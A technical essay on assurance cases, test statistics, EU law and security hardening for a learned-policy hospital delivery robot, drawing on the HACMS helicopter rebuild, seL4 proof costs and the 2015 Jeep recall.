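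*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to policies that learn by trial and error. Such a policy generates its own training data, so in the third stage engineers write plans for training, internal testing and verification instead of assembling datasets. They must also show that the simulator is accurate and covers the operating domain.

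One example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and avoid an obstacle. One requirement is that it "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". This presumably means that at most 10% of missions may end in a collision, but the wording is unclear. Two teams could test different things and both report success, so reviewers should read the claims as carefully as the results.

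### Adding security evidence to the argument

The top claim of the illustrative case excludes interference with the sensors. To remove this exclusion, the makers need a fifth supporting claim, for example that the robot stops if someone blinds or spoofs its laser. The evidence would come from bench tests of the sensor and from the red team. Hawkins and colleagues mention adversarial behaviour as a source of bad inputs, but they devote none of their six stages to attackers.

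The makers can look for further security claims by asking who could make each assumption false. For example, normal wear is unlikely to ruin the brakes in the month between inspections, but someone with a can of oil could do it in a minute. The monthly inspection therefore supports a claim about accidents but not about sabotage.

A red team's result belongs in the case as a record of effort, not a probability of attack. It goes out of date faster than a braking test result, so each entry needs a date, a software version and a time for review. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that regulators at the 2024 workshop wanted tests to show that the AI and the safety system are independent, and wanted the case to cover fallback modes as well as normal operation.

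### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose a robot fails in each run with probability p, and one run does not affect the next. The probability that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record at the 95% level, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To claim a failure rate below one in 1,000, the makers need about 3,000 clean runs. If one run fails, they need about 4,740 in total. If they repair the fault instead, they have a new version, and the old runs count only as far as the makers can show that the repair left the tested behaviour unchanged.

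Once the makers have repaired the braking evidence, rows 2 and 3 will each support a limit of one in 2,000, for a combined limit of one in 1,000. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the makers can be at least 90% confident that both are right.

A rate of one breach in 1,000 encounters is enough for an escorted trial but not for ordinary service, because a robot that meets 300 people a day would have a breach about every three days. Showing that a robot meets a limit of one breach per year would require about 330,000 encounters without a breach. For failures that could destroy an airliner, aviation authorities use a target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Testing that directly would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340 years for a thousand machines running continuously.

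The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. If testers roll the same dummy along the same corridor 3,000 times, they learn mainly how the robot responds to that dummy in that corridor.

### Why designers argue in layers

Designers can reach much lower rates on paper by combining layers of protection. If A is a failure of the policy and B is a failure of the filter to correct it, then

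P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose the illustrative policy proposes a dangerous movement in one of 1,000 encounters and the filter misses one in 10,000 of those movements. Both then fail in one of ten million encounters. Testing the whole robot to that level would take 30 million encounters without a failure, whereas testing the policy and filter separately would take about 33,000 runs.

The saving disappears if the two failures share a cause. If one in 100 of the policy's dangerous proposals happens in conditions where the filter also fails, the combined rate is about one in 100,000, a hundred times higher. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that redundant components may share software, communications, calibration or a power supply. On the hospital robot, the shared cause could be a wrong braking figure that the makers used in both the training simulator and the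 filter.

The makers should therefore measure the second factor directly. They can test the filter in the scenes where failure searches made the policy behave dangerously, instead of testing it on ordinary deliveries and assuming independence. This does not work against a deliberate attacker, who may look for one action that defeats both layers.

### European law in December 2026

The European Union's old Machinery Directive still applies, but only until 20 January 2027. From that day the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it. Several of its requirements match those of the illustrative robot:

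- Control systems have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause a hazard, and a lost connection must not create one.
- The machine has to protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and be able to show which safety software it has installed.
- A log of interventions and safety software versions has to remain available for five years after each upload.
- A machine with "self-evolving" behaviour and some autonomy must stay within its defined task and movement space. Records of how its safety software made decisions have to remain available for one year.

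According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a third party must assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour. The rule depends on whether the learned part performs a safety function. In the illustrative robot, the conventional checker performs that function, so the policy probably falls outside the rule. If the makers moved the detection of people into a neural network, they would probably need an outside assessor, although it is debatable whether a network with frozen weights counts as "self-evolving".

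In July 2026, the rules changed under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), so the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that no harmonised standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation yet. In the meantime, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act.

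Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* calls this period a "two-year limbo". Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to brake for a worker and leaves no record of why. The complaint is fair on data quality, for which the Machinery Regulation has no specific rules. However, the July law also postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI in other regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028, so machinery is not behind those products. The duty to record safety decisions may cover the forklift from January, but the law requires those records only for national authorities, so the worker might never see them.

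The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers products with digital elements, including robots with Wi-Fi. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 and also apply to products already on the market. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw or a severe incident must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident.

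A flaw that only researchers have demonstrated, like those in Unitree's robots, does not count as actively exploited. The other duties start on 11 December 2027. Mondaq's *CRA Countdown* (2026) lists them, including a risk assessment, secure design and handling flaws throughout the product's life. Medical devices are exempt, but a robot that only carries linen and medicines is unlikely to be one.

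### Which rules cover learned behaviour

| Document | Applies to | Binding? | Covers learned behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU from 20 January 2027 | Yes | Partly, mainly where it performs a safety function |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Connected products sold in the EU | Yes | No, only the security of the product around it |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | No | No, only the platform, including security that affects safety |
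| UL 4600 | Autonomous products, mainly driverless vehicles | No | Yes, as part of a safety case |
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Machine learning in aviation | No | Yes, for systems that assist people or work in a team with them |
| Draft ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | No | Yes, for models trained beforehand on labelled examples |

EASA is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. The joint committee of SAE (G-34) and EUROCAE (WG-114) is writing the draft in the last row. The July 2026 law also affects aviation, because the Commission must now take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

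None of these documents fits the hospital robot's policy exactly. ISO 10218 excludes service robots that the public can approach, so a certificate for a factory arm is little evidence of how safe the same arm would be on a ward. UL 4600 is the closest model for the case, but it sets no pass mark, so the makers and the hospital still have to agree on how many breaches they will accept.

### Which changes reopen which claims

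Under continual assurance, the makers keep the case up to date for as long as the robot operates. They need to know which claims each change affects, because repeating every test after every update would take too long. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes an update that keeps a component's agreed interface, which may need only local checks, from a change to the boundary between components, which can invalidate several claims at once. For the illustrative robot, the makers could prepare a list like this:

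| Change | Claims that reopen | New evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New policy weights | How often the filter has to act; resistance to signs and hidden triggers | A fresh failure search, and tests of the policy with the filter, monitor and backup |
| New Wi-Fi driver | Isolation, timing and message checks | A check of the permissions, and replayed and delayed messages |
| New wheels or brake pads | Stopping distance, the filter's settings and the training simulator | Braking tests on every type of floor |
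| New flooring or lighting | Stopping distance, or detection of people | Tests in the altered corridor |
| A published flaw in the kernel | Isolation, and every claim that relies on it | An analysis of whether this configuration has the flaw |

The first row needs the most care. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that retraining can upset a monitor's calibration or make a filter less compatible with the policy, even if the robot gets better at its task. Makers should therefore test the new policy with its safeguards in place rather than compare policies without them.

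Software can help find the affected claims. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) describes ReASSURE, a method that identifies which parts of an assurance case are affected by an update or a persistent alarm, and uses cost estimates to decide which evidence to renew first. The method can follow only the links that people have recorded. For example, if nobody has recorded that the simulator uses figures for the old brakes, the method will not flag the training claims for review when the brakes are replaced.

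The law offers a weaker trigger. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change is a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it and it creates or increases a risk that calls for certain new protective measures. A manufacturer's planned retraining would not normally qualify, however much it changes the robot's behaviour. A hospital that fits a heavy lifting arm might make such a modification, and would then take on the manufacturer's duties. The Cyber Resilience Act uses the same term, and the Commission's guidance on that law explains what the term covers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for businesses to tackle sweeping new cybersecurity demands*.

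### Releasing an update in stages

For a new policy on the illustrative robot, the makers could proceed in four steps:

1. For a week, ten robots compute the new policy's movements while the old policy drives. This reveals disagreements, but not where the new policy would have taken the robot.
2. One escorted robot uses the new policy at 0.5 metres per second for ten days and meets about 3,000 people.
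3. Twenty robots use it at full speed for ten days and meet about 60,000 people. With no breaches, this supports a limit of one in 20,000.
4. The rest of the fleet receives it.

The makers should set the conditions for each step before it starts. Breaches are too rare to give an early warning, so the makers should also count how often the filter intervenes. If the filter intervened in 2% of encounters with the old policy, they would expect about 60 interventions in the second step, and 90 would be a good reason to stop.

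*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each version with the previous one. This works for a single update, but small losses can accumulate. If the makers accept a 5% higher intervention rate with each update, the rate can rise by 63% over ten updates. They should also compare every version with the first one the hospital approved.

Rolling back to the previous version conflicts with the rule that the robot refuses old software. The makers can resolve this by signing the old policy again as part of a new release that keeps the latest security fixes. They have to test that combination in advance, because there will be no time to test it when they need it.

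When an attack is already under way, a patch may have to go out within hours, but a full round of tests takes weeks. The makers can first restrict the robot, for instance by disconnecting it from the Wi-Fi or halving its speed, and then install the patch after testing only the claims it affects.

### Incidents and withdrawal

Staff should report near misses, unexpected stops and manual corrections as well as injuries. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends responding to an incident by making people safe, then preserving the evidence, finding technical and organisational causes, and validating the correction before the robot returns to service. It also warns that a period without recorded harm may reflect light use, cautious staff or poor reporting.

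The hospital and the makers should agree in advance on what would end the robot's permission to operate, and name a person who can withdraw it without asking the sales department. Three conditions suit the illustrative robot:

- The robot moves within half a metre of a person even though the filter received correct readings and was working. This contradicts the argument itself, so every robot with that version stops.
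- Someone has stolen a signing key, and the makers cannot show which robots have installed software signed with it.
- The maker no longer supplies security fixes.

A withdrawn robot still has keys and may contain patient data, so the hospital has to revoke its access and erase its storage before selling it.

### Paperwork written to persuade

The main criticism of assurance cases is that people write them to obtain approval. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official 2009 review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has argued that people asked to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. She would rather engineers tried to show that it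 is unsafe.

Supporters reply that a fixed checklist can also become a formality, and that no established checklist exists for a robot with a learned policy. They add that critics can at least challenge specific claims in a written argument. They also propose recording doubts in the case, each with the evidence that would confirm it, and having independent reviewers add their own. Hawkins and colleagues provide some of this independence by withholding the verification data from the developers.

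These replies are reasonable, but they depend on reviewers who have the time and skill to find mistakes. A hospital can test this with little effort before the real review by giving the reviewers a copy of the case with a few planted errors, such as braking tests run on the wrong floor, and counting how many they find.

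## Building protection in compared with adding it after deployment

A hospital can refuse to buy the next model of a delivery robot, but it still has to decide what to do about the robots it already owns. Engineers can rebuild such a robot's foundations by moving its old software into compartments and replacing the most critical parts, or they can leave the robot as it is and add a patch, filter or monitor on top. A helicopter from DARPA's HACMS programme provides the best evidence on rebuilding an existing machine.

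### The helicopter that Boeing rebuilt

Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird is a full-sized helicopter that can fly with two pilots, one or none. Its designers had concentrated on safety, not security. In 2013 the HACMS red team broke into the original version and, according to Klein and colleagues, could have crashed it or sent it anywhere they liked.

Like the HACMS quadcopter, the helicopter had separate flight and mission computers. The mission computer ran a single large program on Linux. Boeing's own engineers, who were not specialists in formal proof, did most of the rebuilding. Klein and colleagues describe it, in simplified form, as four steps:

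1. The engineers moved the whole program, including Linux, into a virtual machine on the seL4 kernel. This only prepared for the next step.
2. They split the program. One virtual machine communicated with the ground station, another navigated by camera, and a small separate component gave both of them access to the network. The engineers allowed only the messages that these parts needed.
3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management software to run directly on seL4. They used Ivory, the memory-safe language from the HACMS quadcopter. The camera and Wi-Fi software stayed on Linux in its own compartment, because rewriting it would have taken too much work for the benefit.
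4. They analysed what an attacker could do from each part. Someone who hijacked the network component could only tamper with encrypted traffic. Someone who hijacked the camera compartment could send false data to the mission manager, which therefore had to check what it received.

The rebuilt helicopter first flew 18 months earlier than planned. Fisher and colleagues report that the safety pilot noticed no difference in how it handled. The red team then had six weeks to attack it. Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the attackers had all the relevant documents and source code and had taken part in design meetings.

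The attackers could not break in remotely. Even when the programme gave them root access in the Linux compartment, as if an attack on the camera software had already succeeded, they could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight software. On the quadcopter, they launched the same kind of attack during flight and destroyed the vision program, but the aircraft kept flying normally.

In the programme's last phase, the engineers added a geofence, a monitor that overrides any command that would take the helicopter out of its permitted area. In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission around the hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its course and the pilot never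 touched the controls.

This is strong evidence that a late rebuild can work, but weaker evidence about which step mattered most, because nobody had the same attackers test a Little Bird with only encryption added, or one designed for security from the beginning. The geofence also depended on a correct specification. Draper Laboratory's account of the programme says one remaining flaw was that an aircraft could leave its permitted area.

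### Why the rebuild did not verify the old code

Fisher and colleagues advise "Don't verify existing code artefacts", a lesson from their programme that seems to contradict the helicopter example. Specialists who want to prove old code correct must first work out what it should do by studying the code and its documents. The original programmers also made many choices without a proof in mind, some of which make a proof needlessly hard.

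Boeing's engineers followed this advice. They isolated part of the old mission program and replaced the rest, without proving any of it correct. The main proof covered the seL4 kernel, whose developers had written the code and its proof together. The late rebuild therefore relied on a component that was secure by design.

It also relied on the helicopter's flight computer already being separate, and on isolation being enough to enforce the security properties that mattered. Klein and colleagues warn that the method is less beneficial when a property depends on many trusted components or on very large ones. If the illustrative hospital robot runs everything from the camera to the brakes on one small computer, its makers may have to add a second computer before they can separate anything.

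The table compares the three approaches.

| | Designed in from the start | Added late by rebuilding | Added late on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | seL4; the HACMS quadcopter | The Little Bird | Unitree's patches; a filter around a finished policy |
| What changes | Everything, before release | The structure and the critical parts | Little or nothing underneath |
| Best evidence | Proofs, and a red team that failed to break in | A red team that failed even with root access to one compartment | Repairs of known flaws; trials of single filters |
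| Main weakness | Existing products get no benefit | The old hardware has to be suitable | Undiscovered flaws keep their full reach |

Even the quadcopter is an imperfect example of the first column, because the researchers started from a commercial model and replaced most of its software. No one appears to have compared the three approaches by building the same robot each way, on equal budgets, and giving each version to the same attackers.

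### The labour cost of proof

Fisher and colleagues report that seL4's developers spent two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and nine improving their proof tools. The proof has about 480,000 lines, or 48 for every line of the kernel.

Klein and colleagues put all the proofs about seL4, including later ones about security, at 18 person-years. Design work brings the total to 20. L4Ka::Pistachio, a similar kernel without proofs, took six, so the verified kernel took about 3.3 times as much work, or about 4.8 times if one includes the nine person-years spent on tools.

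Klein and colleagues also estimate that certifying a program of this size at the highest level of the Common Criteria, an international security standard, would take more than 45.9 person-years. The figure comes from a cost model rather than a real project, so their claim that proof is less than half as expensive calls for some caution.

Kernels are unusually hard to verify. CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a compiler's correct behaviour is easier to define than a kernel's, and that a compiler's work divides into more than ten stages that people can verify one at a time. The parts of a kernel depend on each other too closely to verify one at a time.

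At seL4's rate of 13 person-years for 10,000 lines, ten million lines of ordinary software would take 13,000 person-years to verify. Robot makers can avoid this by reusing seL4 and its proofs, which according to Klein and colleagues reduces the proof work for each suitable new system to weeks. Both new and rebuilt robots can reuse them. A rebuild also requires splitting up the old software, and neither account of the helicopter gives the hours that Boeing's engineers spent doing this.

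### Whether AI-written proofs have cut the cost

Several groups tested AI on proofs about systems software in 2026. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) examines the use of language models to prove theorems about seL4. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (March 2026) describes two reasoning models that failed on a theorem from seL4. Both identified where the theorem came from, but neither correctly used a proof command that seL4's developers rely on. To address this, the researchers had a specially trained model propose each step and a conventional program repair its mistakes.

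By July, such special arrangements looked less necessary. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes giving whole theorems to Claude Code, a general programming agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The paper reports that the agent did better than purpose-built systems, despite having no special training for proofs. Its proofs were in Coq, whereas seL4's are in another proof language, Isabelle.

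Stronger models have appeared since, so the failures reported in March are poor evidence of what AI can do now. However, the number of theorems that an AI system proves doesn't show how much labour it saves. People still have to decide what the software should do and keep the proofs up to date when the code changes. Nobody appears to have published the person-years for two comparable verified systems, one built with AI and one without, so nobody can yet say how much AI would reduce the 11 person-years spent on seL4's proof.

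If proofs took less work to produce, there could also be less reason to avoid verifying old code. An AI agent can read a million lines of it quickly, but can't tell from the code alone whether its present behaviour is what the designers wanted.

### The Jeep recall

In 2015 Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek remotely took control of a Jeep Cherokee while a reporter from *Wired* was driving it on a highway. They operated the air conditioning, radio and windscreen wipers, then disabled the transmission, which slowed the car to a crawl. Fisher and colleagues point out that the attack revealed no fundamentally new kind of weakness, since researchers had taken over a car remotely four years earlier.

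The article appeared on 21 July, and two days later Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. *Jeep Defect Investigation RQ15004*, a summary of the US road-safety regulator's inquiry, describes the repairs. Fiat Chrysler and Sprint, its mobile network provider, blocked access to a communications port that should not have been open. By 27 July they had also blocked the known weaknesses in short-range wireless, and a software update dealt with others. In August Fiat Chrysler added 7,810 Jeep Renegades, which needed a radio software update (Fortune, 2015).

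FCA's letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, described the problem as a safety defect that could have caused a crash without warning. The regulator's staff examined 30 reports of suspected hacking, 26 of which came after the article appeared, and confirmed none.

The recall shows that a patch issued after deployment can fix a known flaw quickly, especially when a network operator can block access to it remotely. But the repairs in the regulator's summary did not separate the radio from the steering and brakes, so an attacker who found another flaw in the radio might have reached the same controls.

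The sources don't include the cost of the recall. If, for example, each vehicle took half an hour of work, the total would be 700,000 hours, or almost 400 person-years, about 20 times the work that went into seL4 and its proofs. A verified kernel would not have closed the open port, but if engineers had used one to isolate the radio, an intruder might not have got beyond it.

### Do late fixes cost many times more?

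Engineers often justify early work on safety with the rule that a mistake costs far more to fix later. One well-known chart shows the cost rising a hundredfold on large projects before delivery. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) found that nearly every citation of the rule led back to a 1981 textbook by Barry Boehm or to related works. They also examined a table that cites nine sources for the rule and found that only one used real project data, while several used made-up examples.

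They then tested the rule on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had recorded where each defect arose, when they removed it and how long that took. The table gives median times per defect.

| Where the mistake arose | Fixed at the first review or inspection | Fixed in system testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
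| Design | 11 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Code | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |

The only statistically significant increase in fix time was for planning mistakes that developers didn't find until they tested individual units of code. These took three times as long to fix. The medians for requirements mistakes don't reflect the slowest fixes. One in ten of these mistakes took at least 42 minutes to fix when developers found it at the first review, and at least 126 minutes when they found it in system testing.

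The results show that the rule isn't universal, but they don't cover recalls, because the data stop before deployment. Half the projects lasted 61 days or less, and only two were classed as embedded systems, although 19 were in aviation and 15 in medical devices. All of them used a disciplined method that encourages developers to find mistakes early. The institute that employed two of the researchers developed this method. Menzies and colleagues say that the rule may still hold for high-assurance or architecturally complex software, and a robot's software is often both.

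The evidence that fixing defects early costs less is also poor. Engineers from Toshiba reported that fixing a defect after delivery on a large project cost 137 times as much as fixing it early, and engineers from IBM reported 117 times as much, but neither group provided the data.

The recall and the study concern different parts of the cost. Once a maker has sold N robots, a late repair costs

C = F + Nc,

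where F is the engineering work and c is the cost of updating one robot. Menzies and colleagues measured work of the first kind, before release. In a recall, the second term can be much larger.

Suppose the makers of the illustrative robot could build in a protection with 1,800 hours of work. Adding it later would take 500 hours of engineering and a two-hour visit to each of 2,000 robots, or 4,500 hours in total. Building it in early then takes less work on average if the chance of needing it is above 40%. If the robots can install the update remotely, adding it later takes only about 500 hours, so waiting takes less work even if the makers are certain to need the protection.

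The formula leaves out anyone who is injured before the repair. It also applies only if the robots can install updates securely, and makers have to build in that ability before they sell the robots. Fisher and colleagues add that society has not traditionally held software makers responsible for flaws in their code. A maker can therefore save money by delaying protection while hospitals and patients bear the harm.

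### Adding protection to a learned policy

Engineers can isolate a policy after it is finished, as Boeing's engineers did with the camera software, and route its commands through a checker. Topcu and colleagues recommend this kind of design for parts that nobody can verify.

A run-time filter of this kind can enforce a limit even if engineers add it late. Engineers added the Little Bird's geofence in the last phase of HACMS, and F-16s had been flying for decades before they received their ground-collision system. Both systems check conditions that conventional sensors and maps can determine, and both use controls that the aircraft already had. A filter added late to the hospital robot needs a laser that detects patients from far enough away, brakes strong enough to stop in time, and a computer that an intruder in the policy's compartment cannot reach.

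A learned guard is easier to add because it can use the policy's own signals, but it lowers the risk without eliminating it. SimpleVLA-Guard, which Zhang and colleagues trained on harmful runs, still missed many attacks and did worse on new tasks.

Adding a filter late can make the robot less useful. The robot-arm tests by Huang and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. The filter prevented collisions even without varied demonstrations, but the policies needed them to work well under the filter.

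That experiment compared training data rather than the timing of protection, since makers could in principle collect the varied demonstrations and retrain the policy after release. No study appears to have followed two otherwise identical robots with learned policies, one protected from the start and the other after deployment, and counted their accidents, successful attacks and costs.

### The case for adding protection late

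Klein and colleagues observe that engineers seldom get the chance to design a system for security from scratch. Waiting for a new generation of robots would leave a hospital's existing ones exposed for years. The helicopter example supports protecting existing systems, but more by rebuilding them than by patching them. A hospital with a choice should ask the maker both whether it has fixed the latest flaw and whether it can isolate the policy and the network software.

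Topcu and colleagues accept that designers can't predict every eventuality in an open environment. This uncertainty is a reason to build in logging and secure updates, because a maker can learn from an unforeseen hazard only if the robot records what happened and can install a correction. Many other hazards are already familiar, such as letting a car's radio control its brakes.

Early release can also speed up learning. Menzies and colleagues note that Facebook could distribute a new version of its software within half an hour every day, which let its developers correct mistakes almost immediately. Formal proof slows that cycle, and a 2006 study estimated that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. But a robot's mistake can break someone's hip before the correction arrives. Attackers also learn from systems in use. Topcu and colleagues describe patching as an arms race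 in which the attackers seem to adapt faster, although AI tools have since sped up both sides.

Menzies and colleagues describe a compromise from the US military. Engineers design the basic structure of a system such as an aircraft carrier in advance, because early mistakes in it may be too expensive to correct. They then develop applications, such as radar displays, in short cycles. The hospital robot's makers could likewise settle the brakes, sensors, computers, compartments, keys and update system before release, then improve the policy and the screens from experience, provided each new version passes its tests.

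### What makers can still add

The table applies the evidence to the illustrative robot. The prices are descriptive because nobody has measured them side by side.

| Protection | Can the makers add it late? | Price or obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of a known flaw | Yes, often within days | A visit to each robot if it cannot install updates remotely; similar flaws may remain |
| Authenticated commands and a separate key for each robot | Yes | New keys for the whole fleet, and revocation of the old ones |
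| Isolation of untrusted software | Yes, by rebuilding | Splitting and partly rewriting the software, new tests and perhaps a second computer |
| An enforced limit on speed, position or distance | Yes, if the sensors and brakes are good enough | Fewer completed tasks, at least until the makers retrain the policy |
| A policy that proposes fewer unsafe movements | Partly | Retraining or a learned guard, a fresh failure search, and no guarantee |
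| Proof that a large existing program is correct | Not realistically so far | The makers have to replace its critical part with a small new program |
| Proof that a large camera-based policy is always safe | No, and they can't build it in early either | No current method can do it |
| Stronger brakes, longer sensor range or a start-up check fixed in the chip | Not through software | New parts; a lower top speed can make up for weak brakes or a short sensor range |
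| A record of where the training data came from | No, if nobody kept one | Retraining on data with known origins |
| Prevention of injuries and data leaks before the repair | No | None of the later measures can undo them |
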